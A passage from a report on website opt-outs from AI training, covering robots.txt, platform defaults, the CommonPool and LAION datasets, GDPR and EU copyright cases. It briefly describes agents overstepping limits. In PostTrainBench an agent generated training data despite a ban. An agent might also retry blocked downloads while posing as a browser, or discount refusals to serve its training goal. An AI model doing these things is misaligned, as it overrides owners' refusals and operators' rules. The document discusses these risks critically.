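1. A site's robots.txt file disallows CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler.
2. CCBot reads the file and does not fetch the site's pages.
3. The site therefore rarely gets into Common Crawl's index.
4. Somebody compiles a list of domains from the index, and the site is not on it.
5. A researcher or an agent works through the list and never opens the file that contains the refusal.

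The figures fit this explanation. In the registry sample, 2.75% of the sites missing from the list blocked CCBot, compared with 0.35% of those on it. Opt-outs that did not name CCBot were no more common among the missing sites than among the listed ones.

The omission also skews the data on who sets the opt-outs. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt contains "ai-train=no", as Shoptet's does, but it also disallows CCBot, GPTBot and other training crawlers. Of the 47 sampled sites that used it, 46 were missing from the list. Shoptet's shops stay on the list because their opt-out line doesn't block any crawlers. As a result, vendor defaults account for 71% of opt-outs on the Slovak list but only 30% in the registry sample, where individual files make up 47%. Shoptet's setting dominates the opt-outs that a user of Common Crawl would find, but probably not those of the Slovak web as a whole. The Czech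 registry does not publish its domains, so nobody can make the same check there.

If a data-selecting system takes its text from Common Crawl's latest archive, it will not get text from the missing sites, because their owners' refusals have worked. But it would be wrong to assume that Common Crawl had already removed everyone who objects. About 88% of the opt-outs on the Slovak list do not name CCBot, so Common Crawl may keep collecting those sites' pages. To respect those opt-outs, the system would have to check each site's robots.txt itself.

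A system might instead start from the list and then browse the live web. It will encounter refusals more often as it follows links to unlisted sites, because 4.78% of the unlisted Slovak sites opt out, against 2.94% of the listed ones. If it checked a few hundred listed sites, found hardly any refusals and stopped checking, it would make more mistakes on the unlisted ones. It could not treat a site's absence from the list as a warning either, because the list covers under a quarter of registered Slovak domains and about 97% of the unlisted sites that responded do not block CCBot.

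### Opt-outs before and after 2023

Lists of popular sites produce much higher rates than lists of ordinary ones. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked the million most visited websites, while *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) sampled young software and finance companies, whose websites are meant to be found.

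| Sites | Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| German domains on Common Crawl's list, 2026 | Any opt-out | 0.70% | Lawenda |
| Start-ups, 2026 | Block at least one AI training crawler | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |
| Slovak registry sample, 2026 | Any opt-out | 4.30% | Lawenda |
| Top million sites, 2025 | Block GPTBot | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Top thousand sites, 2025 | Block GPTBot | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
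| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt, 2025 | Block at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |

The measures differ, but not by enough to explain a range from under 1% to 60%. A collector that favours well-known sites will often encounter refusals, while one that gathers product pages from small shops will seldom see any unless the shops' platform has added them. Only 4.0% of shopping sites in the top million blocked GPTBot.

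Most of these refusals are recent. For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 domains behind three large training sets, using archived copies of their robots.txt files and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, sites that completely barred at least one major AI or archiving crawler supplied about 1% of the text. By April 2024 they supplied 5% to 7%. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. The increase began just after OpenAI and Google announced crawler names that sites could block.

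From the start, site owners blocked some AI companies more than others. Across the largest domains in C4, one of the three training sets, they barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text and Meta's from 4.1%. This is probably because more owners knew OpenAI's crawler by name, rather than because many had a considered reason to trust Meta so much more.

Longpre and colleagues found that sites whose terms of service restricted crawling supplied 45% of C4, and that the terms often contradicted the same site's robots.txt. Lawenda found opt-outs from AI training or text and data mining in the terms of fewer than 0.1% of sites. Longpre and colleagues counted any ban on crawling and gave large sites more weight, which probably explains most of the difference.

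The audit was meant to measure the intentions of website administrators. A newspaper's robots.txt file is probably a fair guide to those intentions. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 26 reputable news sites switched from partially allowing Perplexity's crawler to fully banning it within about a month of June 2024 press reports that it had ignored robots.txt. On a Shoptet shop, a similar change might have happened without any decision by the owner.

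### The news that stays open

In the table, 60.0% of reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers, compared with only 9.1% of misinformation sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues started from 3,369 reputable and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. The gap has widened quickly since September 2023, when the rates were 23% and 4.6%. Popularity alone doesn't explain the gap, since most of the best-known misinformation sites also left AI crawlers unrestricted.

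Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap for GPTBot. Of the outlets with high factual standards, 55.4% blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those with low standards. Both studies used the same organisation's ratings, so any errors in those ratings would affect both.

A collector that obeys opt-outs will therefore collect a different mix of news. Of the sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' sample that had a robots.txt file, 13% were misinformation sites. If the collector skipped every site that barred an AI crawler, 1,271 reputable sites and 448 misinformation sites would remain, raising the misinformation share to 26%. A model that judges quality as it collects could filter out the misinformation sites, but it could not replace the reporting it had skipped on reputable sites.

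Existing training sets show signs of such a shift. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not show that opt-outs caused the fall.

Some misinformation sites block AI crawlers that they don't bar in robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name ClaudeBot, 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked them, slightly more than the 24.8% of reputable sites. Of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both of the Anthropic crawler names tested, only one also barred both in robots.txt. An agent using a browser's name would find no rule on a site that blocks crawlers without listing them there, and might also get past the block.

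### What a model can infer from a line, or from its absence

In *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression*, Vaughan (2026) distinguishes whether software can parse and interpret a statement from whether anyone can verify it. A model can easily parse and interpret "ai-train=no" on a Shoptet shop, but the line doesn't show whether the shop owner has ever seen the setting.

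A rough calculation suggests that few owners may have actively chosen the opt-out. About 60% of Shoptet's shops have the line. If Shoptet's customers had switched on an opt-out at the same rate as Cloudflare's most active group, 2.1%, only about one in 29 of the shops with the line would have it without the default.

That does not mean the other 28 disagree with it. Most of the artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed had never heard of robots.txt, yet many wanted to use it once they understood it. People who don't act may not know they have a choice, may not care, or may be content with the default. Shop owners may also have mixed interests. MediaGuru's *AI přivádí na e-shopy 0,3 procenta návštěv, jejich konverze jsou ale vyšší* (2026) reports that AI services bring only 0.3% of visits to Shoptet's shops, but that those visitors are more likely to buy. Brejlová's *Počet objednávek, které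 přivedla AI, se v českých e-shopech od ledna zdvojnásobil* reports that orders from AI have doubled since January 2026. An owner who wants these customers has a reason to keep AI answers open, as the default does, but may have no view on training.

Even a shop owner's deliberate choice may not count as the rights holder's decision, because the owner often has no rights in the content. A shop's product photographs, for example, may belong to the manufacturer, who had no say in the setting. Courts have not settled whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's own decision.

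A data-selecting system should still obey the line. If the owner doesn't mind training, the developer loses one product description by skipping the page, and thousands of similar ones are available. Using the page when the owner does mind overrides a plainly visible refusal. A system that disregarded lines from known templates would also override owners who had looked at the setting and agreed with it. An agent with a training goal would benefit from finding a reason to discount refusals, so its operator should be wary of leaving that judgement to it.

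A setting is stronger evidence of an owner's choice when it differs from the vendor's default. The owners of the 1% of Shoptet shops whose line permits all uses have probably made a choice, and so has a Squarespace customer who switched the opt-out on. To distinguish chosen settings from defaults, a model would need information about each vendor's default on the day it read the file. Defaults can change quickly. A page collected from a Shoptet shop in early August came with no objection, but the same page collected a month later came with one, though the owner may have done nothing in between.

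The absence of an opt-out is harder to interpret. Among the start-ups, 82.1% named no AI crawler in robots.txt, which might reflect a wish for publicity, a lack of interest or a website template. Some owners cannot easily state a preference. In a 2026 post titled *Feature request*, a user of Shopify's developer forum complained that merchants could not add a Content Signal without giving up the robots.txt file that Shopify maintains for them. The user wanted to allow search and AI answers but refuse training, which is close to what Shoptet's customers get by default.

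An owner may also have refused in a form that the model doesn't check for. A working group of the Czech internet association SPIR (2026) tells publishers who object to training to disallow a user agent called "MachineLearning". This is a general label, not the name of a company's crawler, so a program that checks only for GPTBot, CCBot and Content Signals would miss it. The standard is also intended only for mining by web crawlers, so it is unclear whether it covers an agent with a browser. A model could therefore be more likely to miss a publisher's deliberate refusal than a default opt-out that a shop owner has never read.

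Longpre and colleagues state explicitly that they do not claim a site without restrictions has consented. An opt-out rule may allow a developer to treat silence as permission, but that is a convention about who has to act. If Shoptet's line can be dismissed because no owner chose it, then blank files on a platform that offers no setting can't be read as consent either.

Lawenda describes three designs for platforms: keep the default and tell owners about it, ask each owner when a site is set up, or set nothing and leave it to the owner. The first keeps the opt-out on most sites, and the third on hardly any. Asking seems the best basis for consent, since the owner gives the answer. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked new customers whether to block AI crawlers. A collecting system could benefit from asking only if the platform also published whether the owner had answered, because a line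 the owner chose can be identical to one the platform filled in.

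## CommonPool: data collected for one purpose and reused for others

Shoptet's opt-out line applied to future visits and did not affect copies that crawlers had already taken. With CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, an owner's objection can come years after the image was copied. The images come from web pages that Common Crawl archived between 2014 and 2022. The curators published the collection in April 2023, and developers have kept downloading it since. Many owners have objected to AI training in the meantime.

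### A list of links that every user downloads again

CommonPool's curators searched Common Crawl's archive for image addresses and the short descriptions that websites attach to images for blind visitors, which became the captions. They downloaded 16.8 billion pictures, filtered out unsafe ones and those that matched test images, and ran a program that marks faces. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset the curators then released as a table with an address, a caption and some metadata in each row, but no pictures. Users obtain the pictures by running a script that requests each one from its original server.

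The script doesn't read robots.txt, and a rule against CCBot wouldn't cover it because it doesn't use CCBot's name. By default it obeys the X-Robots-Tag header, but it reads the header only after requesting the whole image. An owner who has closed a site in robots.txt would also have to attach the header to every image.

In April 2025, Hong and colleagues ran the script on 12.8 million randomly chosen links, 0.1% of the collection, and 21.4% failed. About a third of the failures were dead links, 19% were "Forbidden" responses from the server, and only about 2% were due to the header. Some of the forbidden pictures opened normally when tried by hand, so those servers had probably blocked the script as a bot.

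An agent running the script could mistake these refusals for technical faults. It would see one download in five fail, and an obvious fix would be to retry while identifying itself as a web browser. Its operator could prevent this by setting the download program to treat "Forbidden" as final and retry only after faults such as a lost connection.

### Where the owners' objections were

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, searched two samples of CommonPool for signs that owners had restricted the use of their pictures. They kept the entries with English captions, of which 4.8 million in one sample and 47.7 million in the other still had a working link. They examined the terms of service and robots.txt files of the 50 domains that supplied the most pictures, which accounted for about 45% of each sample.

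| Signal | Where Lee and colleagues looked | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | Captions, text inside the pictures and embedded metadata, larger sample | 2.6% |
| Watermark | 955 random pictures, labelled by hand | 11.1% |
| Terms of service that prohibit scraping | Top 50 domains, smaller sample | 60.3% |
| robots.txt that closes the whole site to GPTBot | Top 50 domains, pictures whose server returned a file | 47.8% |
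| robots.txt that closes the whole site to CCBot | The same pictures | 27.9% |

The copyright notices alone would amount to about 122 million pictures in the full collection. A program that read only the captions would have found about 8% of them. Watermarks are harder still for software to find. The best of four detectors scored 97 out of 100 on a standard test, but none scored above 55 on pictures from CommonPool. The score combines missed watermarks and false alarms.

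Not all of these signals are refusals of AI training. A copyright notice names an owner, and a watermark may only advertise a photographer's business. Most of the terms prohibit scraping in general, and those that also mention AI cover 3.2% of the pictures. The terms may not be the owner's, either, because nearly half of the pictures are stored on delivery networks and hosting services such as Amazon's, whose terms are weak evidence of what the photographer wants. The relevant conditions would be on the page where the picture appeared, but CommonPool does not list that page's address.

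The robots.txt files are better evidence, because many of them have rules specifically for AI crawlers. Fewer than 2% of the pictures were on sites that barred all crawlers from the whole site, while 47.8% were on sites that barred GPTBot from the whole site.

The figure for CCBot seems odd because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and yet supplied every link. Lee and colleagues suspect that owners blocked CCBot after it had archived their pages. The dates are consistent with this, since the archives end in 2022 and Longpre and colleagues found that most refusals came after mid-2023. Another possible explanation is that the page and the picture were on different sites. CCBot had to check the robots.txt of the page's site, while Lee and colleagues checked that of the server holding the picture, which could already have been blocking CCBot when the page was archived. Archived copies of the robots.txt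 files would show how often each explanation is right.

In either case, blocking the crawler that collected the links does not protect the pictures. The links stay in the table, and each new user's script sends requests to the servers that blocked the crawler.

### One photograph from archive to model

Suppose the photographer from the earlier examples put a picture on her portfolio site in 2019 and added her robots.txt rules against GPTBot and CCBot in 2024. The dates are invented, but the example follows the same steps as CommonPool.

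| Date | What happens | What an objection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | CCBot archives the page, with the picture's address and caption | A rule against CCBot would keep the page out of the archive |
| April 2023 | The curators list the address and caption | They could leave the row out |
| January 2024 | She blocks GPTBot and CCBot | New crawls stop, but the archive and the list stay as they are |
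| Monday, November 2026 | An agent runs the script, and her server sends the picture | A check before the request could prevent the copy |
| Friday of that week | Training starts | The operator could still delete the copy |
| Afterwards | The model is in use | Nobody can reliably remove one picture's influence without retraining |

Her withdrawal could therefore still work on the Monday and until the Friday, if somebody checks for it. Before the download, the program would have to read the current robots.txt on her server and follow its rules for GPTBot and CCBot, since robots.txt does not name the script. When the picture arrives, the program would check the header and the picture's embedded metadata. Just before training, it would repeat the checks for any picture it had stored for a while.

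If a delivery network hosted the picture, the program would find the network's robots.txt instead of hers. Lee and colleagues recommend that future lists include the address of the original page, so that a program could find her rules.

She can also break the old link without anyone's cooperation, by deleting the picture or moving it to a new address. That does not remove copies on other sites or those held by earlier users. By the time of Hong and colleagues' audit, people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times.

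The curators could remove her row, but old copies of the table would keep it. LAION-5B is a similar list, whose maker was sued in Germany by a photographer. A person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B asked for the records to be removed. One of its developers replied that the hosting website was responsible, since the list's makers were "not hosting any of these images". The user of a list of links does the copying, so if an agent runs the script, its operator is responsible for checks that the curators may seem to have done already.

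### Spawning's case for checking each link

Spawning, a company that runs an opt-out registry, argues that programs should check for opt-outs by each media file's link, at the moment of download. Its *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* gives as the main reason that artists often do not control the sites that show their work. An illustrator cannot edit the robots.txt of a gallery or a social network, but she can register the link to her picture on that site. A program that downloads the picture later also goes straight to the media file, so it may never visit the page or site whose rules the first crawler read.

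Its Do Not Train Registry holds such addresses, and a software package called Data Diligence compares them with a developer's download list. The package also recognises other machine-readable opt-outs, so a developer does not need a separate procedure for each.

Spawning also argues that going back to check robots.txt for each of a billion links would take too much time and computing. This point is weaker, because one robots.txt file covers a whole server, as it would for Craw4LLM. In Lee and colleagues' smaller sample, the top 50 domains had about 22 pictures per server name, and in the larger sample about 50, so checking robots.txt would have added roughly one request for every 22 or 50 pictures.

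A link-based registry is weak because each entry covers one address and not the work itself. If three sites show the same illustration, the illustrator has to find and register all three addresses, and a fourth copy posted next month will need registering too. Lee and colleagues object more generally that opt-out registries leave the burden with owners who may not know that anyone is collecting their work, and they would prefer opt-in.

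An agent has good reason to check both the site's file and the registry. The file covers owners who have never heard of the registry, and the registry covers owners whose works appear on sites they do not control. Neither check would find a refusal stated only in the original page's terms.

### Personal data and the purpose it was published for

The person in a picture may object to its use even when the photographer does not. Hong and colleagues searched their sample for personal information and found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates. They also found 168 résumés and cover letters that they could match to a real person's online profile by at least three details. Some mention a disability, a religion or the birth dates of the applicant's children. They estimate that the full collection contains at least 136,000 such résumés and cover letters.

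The curators tried to protect people by blurring faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring program missed real faces in at least 100 million pictures. Most of the missed faces were small. An agent could also turn the blurring off with one setting, though it would have little reason to, since the curators found that models performed about as well with blurred faces.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers such data even when it is public. Under its purpose limitation rule, an organisation must collect personal data for a specified purpose and may not then use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. A job applicant publishes a résumé for employers to read, and training an image model is a different use.

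The GDPR also requires a legal basis for each use. AI developers mostly rely on "legitimate interest", which does not need the person's consent. People can object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the developer must then stop using their data unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, sets out three conditions for relying on legitimate interest in its final *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026). The interest must be legitimate, the data must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The organisation should assess and document all three before it starts using the data.

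### What regulators and courts have accepted

Meta announced in mid-2024 that it would train on the public posts of its EU users, and gave them until 27 May 2025 to object. The Irish regulator viewed the plan positively. *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that on 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the training. The court accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis for the training, although the posts might include sensitive data and data about minors. It noted that Meta had told users they had a right to object, according to Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks*.

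The ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. Hamburg's data protection commissioner remained critical, and the federal commissioner called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. The ruling also helps a company with user accounts more than it helps a scraper, because Meta could tell its users about the plan in advance and give them a way to object. The developers who download CommonPool have no such relationship with the people whose résumés are in it.

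In its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a July draft open for comment until 30 October, the EDPB accepts that legitimate interest can justify scraping for training, but with conditions. Developers should exclude sites whose operators clearly oppose it, for instance through robots.txt or a captcha. They may also need safeguards such as an opt-out list that people can join before collection starts. A developer that reuses somebody else's scraped data set is responsible for its own use and needs its own legal basis, so it cannot rely on the curators' assessment.

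The draft also states that the absence of a robots.txt file "does not amount to consent". Under an opt-out rule in copyright, a missing file can leave a page's text open to mining even though the people named in it have not consented.

The draft has one short paragraph on purpose limitation, which restates the rule and refers to a 2024 EDPB opinion. For a general-purpose model whose uses are still undecided, it recommends describing the objective of the development, such as whether it is commercial or scientific. If such a broad description is enough, purpose limitation will rarely stop anyone from training on public data, and people will have to rely mostly on the balancing of interests and the right to object for protection.

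On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed on a position under which the GDPR would explicitly name legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for developing and operating AI, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). The privacy group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The change is not yet law, and Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

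### When an agent picks the personal data

Under these rules, a developer is expected to know what it will collect. In its draft, the EDPB describes crawlers that receive their instructions in advance and asks developers to define precise collection criteria before they begin. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a critique from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, points out that developers often cannot know the contents of a broad crawl until afterwards. It argues that they can produce a record of their diligence, which is not the same as making the collection less intrusive.

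When an agent chooses the data, even the sources are unknown at the start. Suppose an operator asks for data to improve a model's medical advice, and the agent later finds a forum where patients discuss their illnesses under their own names. The operator's assessment did not mention the forum, and the GDPR generally prohibits using health data unless an exception applies. The agent would have to leave the forum alone or stop and ask the operator. If it copied the posts, the operator could hardly shift responsibility to the agent, because the GDPR places these duties on people and organisations.

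Unlike an ordinary crawler, an agent can read a page and recognise a résumé or a child's photograph before saving it. But the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines processing to include retrieving and consulting data, so the agent would already be processing the résumé when it read it. A list of permitted source types, fixed before the run, would avoid more of this processing than a filter applied afterwards.

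The right to object is harder to preserve. An agent can choose a source and copy it within seconds, which leaves no time to tell anyone. Its log could at least provide the list of scraped sites that the EDPB recommends publishing, so that people could object before the next training run. Their objections would come too late for the model already trained, because the EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Developers can filter the model's answers, but Privacy World notes that this only hides what it has learned.

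### When a model writes the next training set

A developer can also train on text or pictures generated by another model. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes a late opt-out even less effective. Once a model has learned from a work, its output can train a second model and then a third, and nobody can trace the owners whose work made that output possible. Hutiri and colleagues do not test this, but it follows from what such data sets contain.

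Suppose an image generator has trained on ten million pictures, including 200 of the photographer's pictures of birds. Somebody uses it to make 50,000 new bird pictures and publishes them, and an agent picks them to train a bird-watching app. None of the files has the photographer's name, her address or her metadata. If she withdrew her permission, the agent's operator could not tell which of the 50,000 her work had influenced and would have to discard all of them or none.

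In a combined data set, recording a source and licence for each picture would let a later user remove the museum's photographs. Better records would help less with the generated birds, because even a complete record would list the same ten million sources for every picture.

Hong and colleagues cite research in which image generators sometimes produced near-copies of pictures they had trained on. A near-copy of the photographer's heron could enter the new data set labelled "synthetic" and without any of the signals she had attached to the original.

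The EDPB's draft nevertheless recommends synthetic data as a safeguard, both before collection and afterwards as a replacement for real data. This makes sense for privacy, because an invented résumé doesn't expose a real person's details. But the draft sets no condition for the data used to train the generator. If the generator learned from the résumés in CommonPool, replacing them with invented ones protects those applicants from further exposure but also removes the last sign that their data contributed.

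Generated data is convenient for an agent because there are no dead links, robots.txt files or acceptance pages to deal with. In PostTrainBench, an agent whose training runs had failed for hours used GPT-4o mini to generate examples, despite a ban on doing so. Strict checks on downloads could lead more agents to generate data, which those checks would not flag.

An operator can keep some of the connection between an example and its source by recording how each example was made. If the agent pastes an article into a prompt and asks a model to turn it into questions and answers, the download program could store the article's address with every example, and the operator could delete them all if the publisher later objected. When a model generates examples from its general training alone, there is no address to store. The operator can then choose only which model the agent may use, and developers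 often do not disclose what their models trained on.

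## Two European court cases: LAION and Like Company v Google

In the European Union, a site owner's refusal can have legal force, even though crawlers follow robots.txt voluntarily. A 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that use. Courts disagree about which reservations count, and two pending cases may settle part of the question. In Germany, a photographer is suing LAION, the non-profit that published the image list LAION-5B. In Hungary, the publisher Like Company is suing Google over its chatbot Gemini.

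### What Article 4 permits

The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns or trends. Article 4 lets companies as well as researchers make copies for this purpose and keep them for as long as the mining requires. This permission applies only if the works are lawfully accessible and their owners have not expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Article 3 gives research organisations and cultural institutions a wider permission for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out of it.

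Under Article 4, terms of service may count as a reservation, which applies to everyone, or form a contract, which binds only those who accepted it. As Lawenda points out, the directive protects the research permission from contracts that contradict it but does not protect Article 4 in the same way. An agent that clicks "I accept" on an archive's website might therefore commit its operator to a ban on mining, even if the ban would not be valid as a reservation.

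Each member state has written Article 4 into its own law. Lawenda compared the wording in five of them:

| Country | What a reservation for online content requires |
|---|---|
| Germany | Machine-readable form, without which it has no effect |
| Poland | A machine-readable format together with metadata |
| Czech Republic | An express statement by machine-readable means |
| Hungary | An objection in advance, in machine-readable form |
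| Slovakia | An express statement, in no particular form |

A plain sentence against AI training might satisfy the Slovak text and fail under the Polish one, although courts have to read both in the light of the directive. The law of the country where the copying happens generally applies, so the website's country may not matter. For example, an agent that saves pages from Slovak shops on a server in Warsaw makes its copies in Poland. An operator who rents computing power and doesn't know where the server is could avoid the problem by respecting any reservation valid in at least one of these countries.

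### The AI Act duty and the missing list

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also requires companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies" (Article 53(1)(c)).

A voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how they can do this. In Measure 1.3, signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and other established machine-readable protocols. Lawenda notes that reservations made in other appropriate forms remain effective, and that following the code does not amount to compliance with copyright law.

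The measure covers crawling by the company or on its behalf. An agent that visits page after page in a browser is arguably crawling. An agent that downloads a finished data set from a sharing site is not, so the code's promise would not oblige its operator to check whether the people whose work is in the data set have reserved their rights.

The European Commission wants to publish a list of generally agreed protocols for reservations. It held a consultation from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, but Lawenda reports that no list had appeared by October 2026. With a list, the operator of a data-selecting system could program a fixed set of checks instead of leaving the agent to decide what looks like a reservation.

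### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke sells stock photographs through agencies. One of his pictures is in LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and texts, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). In 2021 LAION downloaded the picture from an agency's website so that software could check whether its description matched it. LAION then published the link and the description, but not the picture. The agency's terms prohibited automated programs from accessing the site for any purpose, including scraping.

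The dispute is therefore about a copy that LAION made while selecting data, before any training. Systems that select their own data make such copies constantly, and on the live web Craw4LLM would copy even the pages it never used.

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It applied the German version of the research exception, under which reservations have no effect. The court treated creating a free public data set as non-commercial, even if companies later use it (judgment translated in Pesch (2025), *The case of LAION*). The judges also remarked, though their decision did not depend on it, that a reservation in ordinary language may be machine-readable. According to the Dutch case note *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), they also thought that a licence holder could validly make a reservation.

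Kneschke appealed, and Hamburg's higher regional court announced on 10 December 2025 that it had dismissed the appeal (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). The judges relied on both the research exception and the general mining exception (CMS, *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*). The general exception could apply only if the agency's reservation was invalid, and the judges found it invalid because it was not machine-readable (Westphal and Preiss, *German photographer loses appeal; court rules Laion's scraping met copyright rules*, 2025).

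That finding is narrow. Lawenda reports that the appeal judges said it was disputed whether a notice in ordinary language meets the legal requirement, which they described as open to any technology. They mentioned robots.txt and the TDM Reservation Protocol as forms under discussion. LAION also made its copy in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a court judging the same notice by 2026 technology could reach a different result.

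The judges allowed a further appeal because of the "fundamental importance" of the legal questions, according to heise online's *AI Training*. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026. The court's announcement, reproduced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), describes the issue as whether copying a photograph to create a training data set infringes copyright. Zeitgeistish reports that the decision will come on 17 December 2026. The decision may not settle whether an opt-out can be written in ordinary language, because the judges could uphold the dismissal on the research exception alone, or refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice first.

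If the research exception protects LAION, a non-profit research group could probably let an agent collect pictures regardless of reservations, as long as it had lawful access. Companies that use the resulting list would not share that protection. As with CommonPool, each company downloads the pictures again, and one that does so in the EU for commercial training has to rely on Article 4, under which reservations count.

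### If a machine can read prose, is prose machine-readable?

The Hamburg court's remark of 2024 supports an argument that becomes stronger as models improve:

1. The law requires a reservation that machines can read.
2. Language models can read ordinary prose, including terms of service.
3. A reservation in ordinary prose is therefore machine-readable.
4. A collector that uses such a model has to respect it.

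The judges thought it would be inconsistent to let developers use the mining exception to build models that understand text without expecting them to use such models to find objections. They also cited the AI Act's reference to "state-of-the-art technologies". The argument applies better to a data-selecting system than to an ordinary crawler, because the system's model already reads each page to judge its value. The operator could hardly claim that the model understood an article on kidney disease but not the sentence below it that forbids AI training. The system's log might even show that the model had read that sentence.

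Opponents rely on Recital 18 in the directive's explanatory preamble, which treats machine-readable means as the only appropriate way to reserve rights in online content. The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, whom Lawenda quotes, calls the Hamburg remark "contrary to Recital 18". On this reading, "machine-readable" refers to a format made for machines. If the term covered any text that software can interpret, it would exclude almost nothing, and the legislators would have had no reason to include it.

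But the recital gives "metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service" as examples of machine-readable means. Website terms are nearly always prose. The legislators may have had coded terms in mind, but hardly any sites had those in 2019, so both sides can rely on the recital.

The objection from legal certainty seems stronger. If the validity of a reservation depended on each collector's tools, the same sentence would bind an agent with a leading language model but not the simple script that downloads CommonPool's pictures. The photographer could not know which collectors her reservation bound. A developer could escape her terms by using a cruder tool, and a notice that had no effect when she wrote it could become binding years later without any change to its wording.

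Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General in the Like Company case, proposes a test that avoids some of these problems. According to the summary in *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), a reservation in the terms of use can suffice if current crawlers reliably understand it. The standard is the technology in general use, so a developer would gain nothing by choosing a weak tool. As models improve, more kinds of objection would bind a data-selecting system, but they would also bind its less capable competitors. It would still be uncertain when a given notice becomes valid.

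Evidence on reliability is incomplete. After Lawenda revised his program's rules for recognising objections in prose, a language model confirmed 40 of the 49 statements the program had flagged. It confirmed 120 of 121 when opt-outs of all forms were included, almost all of them coded. Fixed rules are evidently less dependable on prose, but because the language model was the judge, the comparison doesn't show how often such a model is wrong.

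The agency's terms in the Kneschke case prohibited automated access for any purpose but did not mention mining or AI. Terms like these are especially hard to interpret because a model can parse every word correctly and still fail to predict whether a court would regard them as an express reservation against mining.

The effect of accepting opt-outs written in prose depends on whether courts also count general bans on bots. If they accept only explicit refusals of mining or AI training, little would change. Lawenda estimates that counting such refusals when they appear only in terms pages would add about 5%, and at most 12%, to the number of German sites that opt out. If courts also accept general bans, a large part of the web's best-known training data would fall outside Article 4. Longpre and colleagues found that sites whose terms restrict crawling supplied 45% of the text in C4.

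The burden of reading a site's terms is a weak excuse for not reading them, because a collector that takes many pages from the site has to read the terms only once, as with robots.txt.

### Crawler names and platform defaults

A machine-readable reservation can still be insufficient. Lawenda reports two rulings on robots.txt. In a 2024 case about a news monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam found that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. The rulings may be compatible, because robots.txt can be a suitable place for a reservation even if a particular file doesn't contain one that covers the collector in the case.

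The Amsterdam approach would be bad for the photographer from the earlier examples, because an agent with a browser could argue that she had refused two named crawlers, GPTBot and CCBot, and had not reserved her rights in general. Szpunar's opinion gives her limited help. He accepts robots.txt as a common way to opt out, and he also accepts Google-Extended, Google's separate name for AI uses, but a rule under that name is addressed only to Google.

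Shoptet's line, "ai-train=no", refers to a use rather than a company. If it appears in a group of rules for all crawlers, it is a clearer reservation against an unknown agent than the photographer's handwritten list, even though the shop owner may never have seen the line.

Shoptet's line is weak because the platform wrote it, and Article 4 requires rightholders to make the reservation. Courts have not decided whether a platform's default meets this requirement. The closest precedent is the Hamburg appeal ruling, which attributed the agency's reservation to Kneschke. According to Lawenda, the judges treated the agency as a licensee acting within a contract, so a reservation can come from an intermediary.

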